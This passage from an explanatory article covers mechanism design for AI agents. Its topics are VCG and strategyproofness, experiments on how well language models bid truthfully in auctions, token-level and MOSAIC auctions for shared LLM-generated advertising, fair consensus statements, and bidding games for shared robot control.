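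A designer can correct for this by giving some parties more weight. If the Rust user were a small charity, the designer could count its agent's reports double. Rust would then total 120, against 105 for Go and 60 for TypeScript. The Rust agent would pay half of the 65 it costs the others, or 32.5, and reporting honestly would still be its best strategy. But the designer has to set the weights before seeing any reports, and somebody has to judge whose money should count for more.

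Weights are also nearly all that a designer can adjust. In 1979, Kevin Roberts proved that with at least three possible outcomes and unrestricted valuations, a strategyproof mechanism with payments must choose the outcome that maximises a weighted total of the reported values, plus any fixed bonus assigned to that outcome. So no payments could make a rule strategyproof if it always chose the best language for the worst-off user.

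The payments also have to be affordable and to matter to whoever controls the bids. A Go user with only 5 to spend can't pay the 10 that VCG charges, and an agent whose bills nobody checks could claim a value of 1,000 for every outcome it liked. Anthropic's coding agents had no money. A company could give such agents fixed budgets in an artificial currency, but the budgets only restrain the agents if they have something else to spend the currency on.

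### Whether language models bid honestly

Early language models often couldn't work out what was in their interest. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions about economic decisions. The best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, did no better than guessing at finding the best response to another player's move.

In Albayaydh and Zhao's auction experiment, Meta's Llama 4 Scout always bid its exact value, while the smaller and older Llama 3.1 8B almost never did. The experiment used the simplest form of VCG, a second-price auction for one item, with three bidders who valued it at 40, 65 and 90. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most every time, partly because the values were so far apart. Any bid above 65 would have beaten honest rivals, but a bid of 75 would have lost to an honest rival who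 valued the item at 85. The researchers also scored only the winning bids, although the highest losing bid sets the price.

They wrote the auction's rules as a message format for Google's A2A protocol. Each bidder first sends a hash, a short code computed from its bid that conceals the amount but would expose any later change. It reveals the bid only after bidding has closed, so nobody can adjust a bid after seeing the others. Such checks stop some kinds of cheating, but they can't detect a bid that is wrong. In the first run with Llama 4 Scout, the software misread the bids because it took the first number in the model's reasoning instead of the last. The researchers fixed this and repeated the experiment, but in a live auction the wrong number would have counted as the bid.

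*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with people. Three copies of a model bid against each other for one item, and each copy knew only its own value. The table shows the average gap between the bids and the theoretical best bid, as a percentage of the average best bid. The best bid is the bidder's true value in a second-price auction and a fraction of that value in a first-price auction.

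| Bidder | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 27.1% |
| People | 5.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9% | 38.2% |

The figures for people are approximate, because Shah and colleagues reconstructed individual bids from the summary statistics of older experiments. Still, the results favour strategyproof rules, since people and three of the models came much closer to the best bid when bidding truthfully was optimal. GPT-5-mini did well under both rules, and Llama 3 8B did badly under both.

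People in second-price auctions mostly bid too much, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly bid too little. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, looked for the reason in the short plans that four older models wrote before bidding. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to leave room for a profit, which makes sense in a first-price auction but is a mistake in a second-price one. This plan appeared in 66% of GPT-4o's plans for first-price auctions and 68% of its plans for second-price auctions, so the payment rule seemed to make little difference to its approach.

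The models bid closer to their true values in an ascending auction, where the price rises step by step and each bidder only decides whether to stay in or drop out. The incentives are the same as in a sealed second-price auction, but it is easier to see why honesty is safe. While the price is below a bidder's value, staying in for one more step can't hurt, and dropping out earns nothing. Economists call such a mechanism obviously strategyproof, meaning that at any point where a bidder might depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. With values of up to $49, Google's Gemma 3 27B underbid by $5.30 on average in the sealed auction and by $0.30 in the ascending one. GPT-4o's average underbid fell from $3.30 to $0.50. The ascending format doesn't carry over directly to a choice among three languages, where there is no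 single rising price at which to drop out.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues added a short explanation that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays, the average error in the sealed auction fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining what happens after a winning bid and after a losing bid reduced it to $1.29. However, neither improvement was statistically significant in their strictest test. Some prompts that sounded sensible increased the average error, which rose from $3.16 to $3.93 when the models had to consider what their rivals would do, and to $4.71 when the prompt described the bidder as risk-averse. A company that tells its agent to be cautious with money might therefore make it bid worse.

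Reading the plans wasn't a good way to tell which changes worked. The explanation about winning and paying improved the bids, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated the point. When the researchers told the models to consider the worst case, far more plans mentioned it, but the bids barely changed. To check whether an agent bids honestly, an operator should compare its bids with the values it was given.

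More recent models mostly bid honestly without help. The bids of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from their true values by an average of only $0.03. Zhu and colleagues then reworded the same second-price rule, telling each bidder that its "price to win" was the highest bid among the other bidders. Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24. The two GPT models still bid their exact values. In 145 plans, Sonnet 5 correctly derived the best strategy for a first-price auction, which with three bidders is to bid two-thirds of one's value, but applied it to this second-price auction.

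For a strategyproof mechanism, the simplest protection against such errors is to have an ordinary program submit the bids instead of the language model. The best report is the true valuation, so bidding requires no strategic skill. The model is then useful only for working out the valuation.

Evidence from matching, which assigns people to places such as schools or jobs, suggests that incentives explain only part of the models' honesty. Participants submit rankings and no money changes hands, but some matching rules are still strategyproof because each participant cares only about their own place, which limits how they can rank the overall results. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) found that language models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people did under two comparable rules. Formal mechanisms also generally gave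 more stable and efficient results than free negotiation between the agents.

However, the models were not always more honest under top trading cycles, a strategyproof rule, than under a rule that sometimes rewards lying. They may have been honest partly out of habit. If so, they would be honest under VCG, but they might also stay honest under a rule that lets less scrupulous agents exploit them.

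None of these experiments had agents use VCG to settle a choice that bound them all. That task is harder in one respect, because the researchers gave each bidder its value as a single number, whereas the Rust agent would have to estimate three values from an instruction that mentions only Rust. It would also have little reason to get the estimate exactly right. If it reported 70 for Rust instead of 60, Go would still win and its own bill would still be zero, but the other two agents would each pay 10 more. An agent that wanted to harm its rivals could do the same on purpose. Strategyproofness does not rule this out, because the proof assumes that each agent cares only about its own user's result.

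## Several advertisers bidding on one generated text

VCG needs each agent's value for every possible outcome, but a paragraph of text has too many possible versions to list, and a language model doesn't assign values to them. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes an auction that avoids this problem by selling influence over the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Novikov lists this "token auction" in one of the field's newest branches, in which the participants are algorithms and language models.

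In one example, two invented companies, Maui Airlines and Stingray Resort, both want to appear in an advertisement about Hawaii. A simple auction would let the highest bidder write the whole ad, but a language model can easily write one for both companies. The ad might begin "Fly to paradise with Maui Airlines" and then recommend a stay at Stingray Resort. The auction has to determine how prominent each company is in the shared text and how much each one pays.

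### How the token auction mixes several models

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. A program draws one token from it, adds the token to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

In the token auction, each advertiser supplies a model and a single bid. At every step, all the models receive the same text so far, and the auction combines their next-token distributions into one. Let dᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i's model gives to token t, and bᵢ the agent's bid. The simplest way to combine them is the linear rule, an average weighted by the bids:

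q(t) = (b₁d₁(t) + … + bₙdₙ(t)) / (b₁ + … + bₙ).

Suppose an ad can begin with "Fly" or "Stay". The airline's model gives "Fly" a probability of 0.9, and the resort's model gives it 0.1. With equal bids, the ad begins with "Fly" 50% of the time. If the airline bids three times as much as the resort, this rises to 70%. Both models then continue from the chosen word, so after "Fly" the resort's model can still steer the sentence towards a flight to the resort.

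### When a larger bid is sure to help

Bidders need to know that a higher bid gets them a better result. "Better" is hard to define here, because a model's distribution shows which mixture of tokens the bidder likes best but not how the bidder ranks the others. Suppose a bidder's model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The bidder might prefer (0.5, 0.5), which is closer to that distribution, or (0.8, 0.2), which gives more weight to the token it favours.

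Dütting and colleagues leave such pairs unranked. They assume only that the agent prefers (0.7, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.2), since both results err in the same direction and the first errs by less. In general, agent i ranks q at least as high as q′ if, for every token t,

|q(t) − dᵢ(t)| ≤ |q′(t) − dᵢ(t)| and (q(t) − dᵢ(t)) · (q′(t) − dᵢ(t)) ≥ 0.

The second condition requires that q and q′ not lie on opposite sides of the agent's ideal. The order is partial, so some pairs have no ranking.

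The auction should then meet two requirements.

- Payment monotonicity: one bid costs an agent at least as much as another exactly when it leads to a distribution that the agent ranks at least as high. Otherwise, agents would search for bids that get a better text for less money.
- Consistent aggregation: if one bid gives an agent a strictly better distribution than another against some set of rival bids, it never gives a worse one against any other set.

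A rule is called monotone if higher bids lead to better results. Neither requirement includes this property, but Dütting and colleagues proved that any auction meeting both requirements is equivalent to one with a monotone rule, because relabelling the bids turns one into the other without changing the text distributions or the payments. A designer can therefore consider only monotone rules. The proof uses the fact that payments are numbers, so any two can be compared. Payment monotonicity then makes every pair of distributions that an agent can reach by changing its bid comparable too. Consistency keeps the resulting ranking of bids the same whatever the rivals do, so the bids can be renumbered in that order.

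The original proof covered only bids that are fractions, such as 1/2 or 7/100. It puts the fractions in a list and assigns the new numbers by working through it. This method doesn't extend to the real numbers because they can't be listed, and some rankings of sets that can't be listed don't correspond to any numerical scale.

In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) filled this gap by extending the theorem to all non-negative real bids, in one of their case studies of mathematics done with Google's Gemini models. They used a result by the economist Gérard Debreu about when a ranking can be represented on a numerical scale. The extension assumes that preferences are continuous, that an agent is indifferent between two distributions only if they are identical, and that the combining rule is measurable, a technical condition. It makes the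 theory more complete but changes little in practice, because real bids come in whole cents.

The linear rule is monotone. When an agent raises its bid, the probability of every token moves towards the agent's ideal and never past it. A second rule, the log-linear one, averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. It isn't monotone, as an example with three tokens shows:

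| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Agent 2's model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Log-linear mix, equal bids | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Linear mix, equal bids | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both agents want token 1 to have a probability of 0.5. If agent 1 bids nothing, the log-linear rule follows agent 2's model, which gives token 1 that probability. If agent 1 instead matches agent 2's bid, the probabilities of tokens 2 and 3 move closer to agent 1's ideal but that of token 1 moves away from 0.5, so agent 1 has paid for a result it may not prefer.

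Each rule corresponds to a way of training a single model for all the advertisers. The linear rule gives the same result as training on the advertisers' pooled data, weighted by their bids. The log-linear rule gives the same result as reinforcement learning on a weighted average of their reward scores. The linear rule also takes little compute, because the auction can pick one advertiser at random, with probability proportional to its bid, and draw the next token from that advertiser's model alone. Calculating the payments still requires every model.

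### Charging for the words a bid changed

In a second-price auction for one item, the winner pays the smallest bid that would still have won. The token auction applies the same idea to each token by holding the random draw fixed and basing the agent's payment on what its bid changed.

In the Hawaii example, let the resort bid 1 and the airline bid b. The linear rule gives "Fly" a probability of (0.9b + 0.1) / (b + 1). The auction draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "Fly" if the number is below that probability. If the airline bids 1, the probability is 0.5, and three possible draws work out as follows:

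| Random number | Word if the airline bids 0 | Word if it bids 1 | Smallest bid that gives "Fly" | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Fly | Fly | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | Stay | Fly | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | Stay | Stay | 3 | 0 |

The airline pays only when its bid changes the word. Its average payment over all possible draws is about 0.15. If the airline gains a fixed amount v whenever "Fly" replaces "Stay", its best bid is v, for the same reason as in a second-price auction.

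Dütting and colleagues proved that this works with any number of tokens, provided the rule is monotone and agents have the partial order described above. The auction can always arrange the random draw so that raising one agent's bid changes the token at most once, from one the agent considers too likely to one it considers too unlikely. The agent's expected payment is

pᵢ(b) = ½ ∫₀ᵇ ( ‖q(θ) − dᵢ‖ − ‖q(b) − dᵢ‖ ) dθ,

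where q(θ) is the mixture if the agent bids θ, and ‖q − dᵢ‖ adds up the differences between the two distributions over all tokens. The payment therefore grows with how far the bid pulls the text towards the agent's own model. The original paper had the two terms the wrong way round, which would have meant paying the advertisers to take part. Woodruff and colleagues corrected the sign. They also extended the result about the random draw to real-valued bids, for rules that don't jump immediately above any given bid.

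However, in some cases no single way of making the random draw has this property for all the agents at once. The auctioneer can tell one advertiser which word its bid changed, but can't always give every advertiser such an explanation of the same draw.

### What the mixed ads looked like

Dütting and colleagues tried both rules on a modified version of Google's Bard model. They used the same model for both advertisers, with one prompt asking for a one-sentence ad for "Alpha Airlines" and the other asking for one for "Beta Resort". With the linear rule, the ad named both companies when the airline's share of the total bids was between 40% and 75%. With the log-linear rule, it did so only at 45% and 50%.

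The results were worse when the companies were competitors. Beta Resort and Gamma Hotel never appeared in the same ad, which is presumably what both would want. But when the bids were nearly equal, the linear rule produced ads for a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", neither of which exists. Each word was a reasonable draw from the mixture, but the names were useless to both bidders. Dütting and colleagues expect that further training would fix this error. They show only one text for each setting, so we can't tell how often it happens.

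Even when every name is right, an advertiser can pay for text that ends up promoting a rival. An airline might pay for each token of "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the draw for the next token, which goes to a rival's name. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, call this the exposure problem. They also note that an advertiser's bill grows with the length of the text.

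### Submitting a false model

The token auction assumes that the operator knows each advertiser's true model, so an advertiser can choose its bid but can't misreport its distribution. Soumalias and colleagues object that the auction is easy to manipulate without this assumption.

Two advertisers bid 1 each under the linear rule. One wants a certain word to have a probability of 0.6, and the other wants 0.2. If both submit their true models, the word gets a probability of 0.4. If the first advertiser instead submits a model that gives the word a probability of 1.0, the average is (1.0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6, which is what it wanted. The second can respond with a model that gives the word a probability of 0, which lowers the average to 0.5. Neither can then improve its result by changing its model. The submitted models now give the word probabilities of 1.0 and 0, although neither advertiser wants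 a probability that extreme.

Payments don't prevent this. With an honest model and a bid of 1, the first advertiser pays about 0.077 on average for its probability of 0.4. It could submit the false model, bid a third as much, and get the same 0.4 for about 0.030. An extreme model shifts the mixture more, so a smaller bid is enough, and the payment depends on how small a bid would have been enough.

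Dütting and colleagues consider such manipulation implausible, because an advertiser cares about the finished text and would struggle to work out which false probabilities at each step would improve it. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models (Extended Abstract)*, published in 2025 by Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, repeats the argument. It is reasonable for someone adjusting thousands of probabilities by hand, but in Dütting and colleagues' own demonstration, the advertisers' models differed only in their short prompts. An advertiser could add an instruction to name its brand in every sentence and never mention another company. An AI agent could also try many such prompts and keep the one that got the best ads for the least money.

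The operator could write the prompts itself, using a verified description of each company. This would prevent advertisers from submitting false models, but the operator would have to guess what each advertiser wants from the text.

### Choosing among complete replies

Soumalias and colleagues designed MOSAIC, a mechanism that lets advertisers report any preferences and sets payments so that honest reporting is their best choice. It works with complete replies instead of single tokens, so advertisers don't pay for incomplete text.

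The setting is a chatbot's answer to a user's question, such as how to learn a musical instrument online. The platform has a reference model that writes useful answers without advertising. Each advertiser i has a reward rᵢ(y) for every reply y, which plays the role of its valuation and can be negative. The platform wants a distribution π over replies that maximises

(expected total reward to the advertisers) − τ · D(π ‖ π₀),

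where π₀ is the reference model's distribution and τ is a number that the platform chooses. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

D(π ‖ π₀) = sum over all replies y of π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. If the reference model gives two replies probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, changing them to 0.6 and 0.4 gives a divergence of 0.10, and always returning the second reply gives 1.61. Developers use the same kind of penalty to keep a chatbot close to its starting point when they train it on human feedback.

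A known formula gives the best distribution. Each reply's probability is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(total reward for y / τ).

Suppose the chatbot has only two possible replies. Reply A gives general advice and has a reference probability of 0.8. Reply B recommends MusicMastery, an invented seller of online lessons, and has a reference probability of 0.2. MusicMastery gains 2 cents from reply B. InstaTune, an invented instrument seller that would rather not see another company recommended, loses 1 cent from it. Neither gains or loses anything from reply A. With τ = 1, reply A has a weight of 0.8 and reply B a weight of 0.2 × e¹ ≈ 0.54, so the chatbot returns reply B about 40% of the time.

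Nobody can list every possible reply, so MOSAIC has a model write a limited number of candidates, say 20. It computes a weight for each and draws the final reply with probability proportional to weight. The reference model is a poor source of candidates because it almost never names a particular brand, so Soumalias and colleagues instruct it to mention the advertisers and give it a short description of each. To correct for the extra mentions, they divide each candidate's weight by the probability that the model would write it with this prompt. As the number of candidates grows, the resulting distribution approaches the best one.

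### Why honesty pays in MOSAIC

VCG is strategyproof only if it selects the exact optimum, which nobody can compute over all possible replies. MOSAIC's honesty guarantee holds for any list of candidate replies, even a short and badly chosen one.

For a fixed list, let r be the list of advertiser i's rewards for the candidates and π(r) the probabilities that MOSAIC assigns if the advertiser reports r. Write π(r)·r for the advertiser's expected reward. The payment for a report r is

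pᵢ(r) = π(r)·r − U(r),

where U(r) is τ times the logarithm of the sum of all the candidates' weights, minus the same quantity calculated with advertiser i's rewards set to zero. An honest advertiser's expected utility is therefore U(r).

The proof relies on two facts about U. It is a convex function, which means that it curves upwards, and its slope at any report is exactly the list of probabilities π. A convex function never falls below any of its tangent lines, so for a true reward list r and a false one r′,

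U(r) ≥ U(r′) + π(r′)·(r − r′) = π(r′)·r − pᵢ(r′).

The left side is what the advertiser gets by reporting honestly, and the right side is what it gets by reporting r′. The advertiser can't do better by lying, whatever the other advertisers report. The guarantee applies to the expected result, because the final reply is a random draw.

In the example, an honest MusicMastery expects a reward of 0.81 cents, pays 0.38 and keeps 0.43. If it claims that reply B is worth 3 cents, the chance of reply B rises from 40% to 65%, but the payment rises to 0.99 and MusicMastery keeps only 0.31.

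These payments are VCG payments for the smaller problem of choosing among the listed candidates, if the penalty for departing from the reference model is treated as a loss to an additional party. Of the 0.38 that MusicMastery pays, 0.32 is the harm it does to InstaTune and 0.06 is the extra penalty. For the same reason, a lone advertiser still pays the platform for moving the reply away from the reference model.

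An advertiser can still end up with a loss. InstaTune's position in the example is as follows:

| Situation | Chance of reply B | InstaTune's payment | InstaTune's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auction, reference model only | 20% | 0 | −0.20 |
| Auction without InstaTune | 65% | 0 | −0.65 |
| Auction with InstaTune | 40% | 0.12 | −0.53 |

InstaTune does better by joining the auction than by staying out, but it would do best if the platform held no auction. It pays 0.12 to reduce a harm that the auction created. Soumalias and colleagues show that no strategyproof payments could guarantee every advertiser a positive result here while approximating the best distribution. They call MOSAIC "almost" individually rational because an advertiser that loses nothing from any of the candidates never expects a net loss.

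If the candidate texts are fixed, an advertiser is never worse off joining than staying out. It can report zero for every candidate, which costs nothing and has the same effect as being absent, and an honest report does at least as well. However, joining may change the candidates, because the model that writes them is then meant to mention the new advertiser.

This leaves advertisers one way to manipulate MOSAIC. The proof covers the rewards they report for given candidates, but not the descriptions that influence which candidates the model writes. A company might gain by wording its description to get more flattering replies. Soumalias and colleagues compare this to search engine optimisation and say that the descriptions should be factual and easy to check.

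### How MOSAIC did in tests

Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC with Llama 2 7B, a small language model. They wrote 50 user questions, each with two invented advertisers, and ran every question 25 times. Four candidate replies from a model given information about the advertisers came closer to the best distribution than 20 from the reference model. With 20 candidates, the informed model almost matched the researchers' estimate of the optimum. Twenty were also enough with five or ten advertisers.

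Advertisers gained on average from taking part when the informed model wrote the candidate replies. When the reference model wrote them, the replies rarely served the advertisers, who expected to lose by taking part.

Without the part of the payment formula that sets an advertiser's rewards to zero, every advertiser would get the same expected utility, and a company selling internet privacy software might profit from joining an auction about music lessons. Including that part of the formula raised the correlation between an advertiser's reward from participating and its final utility from 0.4 to 0.8.

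MOSAIC needs more computation than the token auction. For a 100-token reply with two advertisers and 20 candidates, it runs a model about 2,060 times, compared with 200 for the token auction. Generating 20 candidates on one GPU took about 60 seconds, compared with 12 for a single reply, although a platform could generate them in parallel on several machines.

These tests don't show that real advertisers would be honest. The researchers calculated each advertiser's reward for a reply as the logarithm of how much more likely the advertiser's model was than the reference model to write it. This lets an advertiser submit a model instead of having to price replies, but a logarithm of probabilities isn't an amount of money. If a company's model favors certain replies twice as strongly as the company's real interest in the sale would justify, the company will pay for influence it doesn't want, and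 the honesty proof doesn't prevent this.

### Readers who cannot bid

The text also affects its reader, who submits no model and makes no bid. In the token auction, the mixture contains only the advertisers' models, so the rule doesn't penalize text that misleads people. Some of the Hawaii ads offered 20% off all flights or a week at the resort for $1,000. The prompts mentioned no discounts or prices, so the model had made them up. An operator could add a model that represents the reader and give it a fixed weight, but someone would have to choose that weight.

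MOSAIC does give the reader some protection through the penalty for departing from the reference model. A larger τ keeps replies closer to what the chatbot would have written without advertising. However, the platform chooses τ and also collects the payments. In the example with two replies, the choice has these effects:

| τ | Chance of the reply recommending MusicMastery | Total payments to the platform, in cents |
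|---|---|---|
| No auction | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.96 |

Each time the platform halves the reader's protection, it roughly doubles its income. The platform may hold back for fear of losing users, but that pressure comes from outside the mechanism and depends on users noticing that the answers have got worse.

The penalty is also a crude measure of the reader's interests. It depends on how likely the reference model was to write a reply, not on whether the reply is true or good for the reader. If the reference model is equally likely to write an accurate recommendation and a misleading one, both get the same penalty. In one sample reply, the chatbot told the user that InstaTune offers apps, software and games, although the description it was given mentioned only musical instruments and learning aids.

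Soumalias and colleagues measured usefulness to the reader only by the reference model's probabilities, without asking any readers. By that measure, the informed model's replies improved with more candidates but remained worse than the reference model's ordinary replies.

It also matters whether readers know they are looking at an advertisement. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) extends the shared ad to generated banner images that feature several winning advertisers. People generally recognise a banner as advertising, but a recommendation inside a chatbot's answer looks like advice. Soumalias and colleagues cite early evidence that generated text can influence what consumers choose. A platform could label paid recommendations, but the payment rule gives it no incentive to do so.

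### Fair statements without bids

Sometimes the readers of a text are also the people whose preferences should shape it, as when a group wants one statement of its shared position. Bidding would give richer members more influence, so Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, designed a method without payments. Each person writes down an opinion, and a language model prompted with that opinion represents them. The probability the model assigns to a statement serves as that person's utility for it. The method treats writing as a search through a tree in which each branch adds a token and each complete path is a statement.

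If the group accepts a random choice, the method sets the probability of choosing each statement to maximise the product of everyone's expected utilities. Suppose two people value statement A at 1 and statement B at 0, while a third values A at 0 and B at 1. If A is chosen with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, the product is p × p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is 2/3. Always choosing A would give the third person nothing. If there is also a compromise statement C worth 0.8 to each person, the product is highest when C is always chosen.

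Blair and Larson use a known result to show that such a lottery is in the core, meaning that no subgroup could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to statements of its own. In the example, the two people who like A have a two-thirds share. Putting it all on A would give each 2/3, less than the 0.8 they get from C. The guarantee covers only the statements in the search tree, and a tree of every possible statement would be far too large to search. If the search leaves out a statement that everyone would have liked, the result can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

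If the group needs a single statement, the method searches for the one that maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied member. Picking the best token at each step tends to produce vague text, because nobody objects to a vague word. Blair and Larson therefore have the search look several tokens ahead or use beam search, which keeps several partial statements as candidates.

They compared these searches with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts complete statements and then improves them through critiques and voting. The score is the statement's perplexity under the least satisfied person's model. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability, so lower scores are better.

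| Method | Average score over three issues |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Looking four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine method, same small model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statements | 15.69 |

The comparison gives the new methods an advantage because they searched for statements that do well on this score. A different model also wrote the original Habermas Machine statements, so the scoring model probably gave them lower probabilities. The comparison doesn't show whether people would prefer the new statements. Blair and Larson checked the models' probabilities against the ratings that 42 people had given to statements about abortion. The match improved when the model was given more of a person's written opinion, but it was still fairly weak with the full text.

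Without payments, people can exaggerate their views without penalty. Suppose three colleagues want a joint statement on how many days a week to spend in the office, and they favour one, two and three days. If each of them likes a statement less the further it is from their own view, the statement that makes the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible says two days. But if the colleague who favours three writes an opinion favouring five, the same rule picks three days, halfway between one and five. Choosing the median view would have kept the answer at two.

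Blair and Larson recommend that groups use the statements as material for discussion, not as binding decisions, until people understand these methods better. A discussion would let the other two colleagues ask whether anyone really wants to be in the office five days a week.

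## Policies that bid for the right to choose the next action

The token auction sells influence over a text one token at a time. *Auction-Based Scheduling* (Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan, 2023) describes a similar auction for the right to choose each action of a shared system, such as a robot. The system is controlled by two policies, which are programs that pick an action for every situation. Each policy has its own objective and starts with a fixed budget. Before every action, both bid at the same time, and neither can bid more than it has. The higher bidder chooses the action and pays its bid to the other policy, which then has more to spend on later steps.

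The single outcome is the path the system takes. The mechanism is budget-balanced. Different companies can build the two policies without knowing each other's objectives. If one company changes its objective, it only needs to replace its own policy.

### How much budget an objective needs

The theory comes from a type of game that David Richman suggested in the late 1980s. In *Richman Games*, Lazarus, Loeb and colleagues proved that every position in such a game has a threshold budget. A policy with more than this share of the total money can reach its goal whatever its opponent does, but if it has less, the opponent can stop it.

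Suppose Alder and Birch share a robot in a corridor with four positions, numbered 0 to 3. The robot moves one position at a time and stops for good at either end. Alder needs it to stop at 0. Alder's threshold T is therefore 0 at position 0, where it has already succeeded, and 1 at position 3, where no amount of money helps. Everywhere else, the threshold is the average of the thresholds at the best and worst positions that the robot could move to next:

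T(1) = ½ (0 + T(2)) and T(2) = ½ (T(1) + 1).

The solution is T(1) = 1/3 and T(2) = 2/3. These are also the chances that the robot would end up at position 3 if a fair coin decided who moved it each time and Alder's opponent always moved it towards 3.

The bid that protects Alder is half the gap between the worst and best next thresholds:

b = ½ (T(worst) − T(best)).

This bid is ½ (1 − 1/3) = 1/3 at position 2 and ½ (2/3 − 0) = 1/3 at position 1. If Alder wins, it pays b, and its budget falls by as much as its threshold does. If it loses, the opponent pays it at least b, which is enough to cover the rise in its threshold even at the worst next position. Alder therefore stays above its threshold in both cases. For example, if Alder has 0.37 at position 1 and loses the bidding, it has at least 0.70 at position 2, where it needs more than 0.67.

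However, the robot could still shuttle between positions 1 and 2 forever. Lazarus and colleagues rule this out by calculating how much money a policy needs to win within a given number of moves. From position 1, Alder can guarantee success in one move with more than 1/2 of the money, in three moves with more than 3/8, and in five moves with more than 11/32. These figures approach 1/3, so with any share above 1/3, Alder can guarantee success within some finite number of moves.

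### When one path can serve both companies

Birch wants the robot to scan a shelf at position 2 before it stops. From position 1, one move achieves this and the other makes it impossible, so Birch's threshold is 1/2. The two thresholds add up to 5/6, which leaves enough money to give each policy more than it needs. Suppose Alder starts with 0.40 and Birch with 0.60. Alder bids according to its three-move plan:

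| Position | Alder's budget | Birch's budget | Alder's bid | Birch's bid | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Birch gets its scan and Alder gets its robot. Taking turns could have failed here if Alder had gone first, because it would have sent the robot straight to 0.

Avni and colleagues proved that two policies can both guarantee their objectives if and only if their thresholds add up to less than 1. If Birch instead wanted the robot to stop at position 3, its threshold would be 2/3 and the total would be 1. No split of the money could then guarantee both objectives, and in fact no path satisfies both.

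The test can also fail when a suitable path exists, because each threshold is calculated for an opponent that only obstructs. Avni and colleagues describe two ways to relax this assumption. In the first, each policy assumes that the other is rational and will never make its own goal impossible when it has an alternative. In one example, this lowers both thresholds from 1/2 to 1/4. If each policy only has to reach one of its targets, the two share at least one target, and no position offers more than two moves, assuming rationality is always enough to guarantee both objectives. The second is a contract that bars each policy from moves that would satisfy its own objective but ruin the other's. This helps in more cases, but the two companies have to agree on the contract beforehand.

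Policies that prepare for the worst case often earn more than they can guarantee. *Analyzing the Interaction of Optimal Strategies in Mean-Payoff Bidding Games* (Almagor, Avni and Ewaied, 2026) gives an example in which pairs of policies bid forever and earn points along the way. The most each policy could guarantee itself was an average of zero points per step. One pair averaged 0.5 each, and a pair whose interests clashed more averaged 0.41 and 0.47.

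### Bidding more than a position requires

A policy that exaggerates its need can lose a game it was certain to win. Suppose the robot is at position 2, Alder has 0.70, and an opponent with 0.30 wants the robot to stop at 3. A bid of 1/3 is enough, because the opponent can't match it. If Alder bids 0.50, it also wins the bid, but the robot reaches position 1 with Alder holding only 0.20, below its threshold of 1/3. The opponent now has 0.80 and can force the robot to position 3. Bidding too little is just as dangerous, because if Alder bids 0.20, the opponent can bid 0.25 and end the game at once.

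An agent could gain by exaggerating under the warehouse's compensation rule, but here exaggerating costs the bidder money, which goes to its rival. The auction still isn't strategyproof. If Alder knew its opponent was about to bid 0.05, it could lower its bid to 0.06 and still win, paying less.

Overbidding also has no cost near the end of the game. Lazarus and colleagues assume that money becomes worthless when the game is over, so a policy one step from its goal can bid everything it has. The size of that bid therefore does not measure how much the goal matters to the company behind the policy.

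### Objectives that appear and disappear

Avni and colleagues' method needs a complete map of the possible positions, and its objectives must stay fixed while the system runs. *Bidding Games on Markov Decision Processes with Quantitative Reachability Objectives* (2024) extends the underlying theory to systems where actions have partly random results. In *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, Shabadi and Mallik (2026) avoid needing the map by training the policies through trial and error.

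Their main example is a robot that feeds cats in a shelter. The cats move around, and new requests for food appear over time, each expiring after a while. Every active request gets its own copy of a policy. The policies bid every few steps, and the winner controls the robot until the next auction. The system removes a policy when its cat has eaten or its request has expired.

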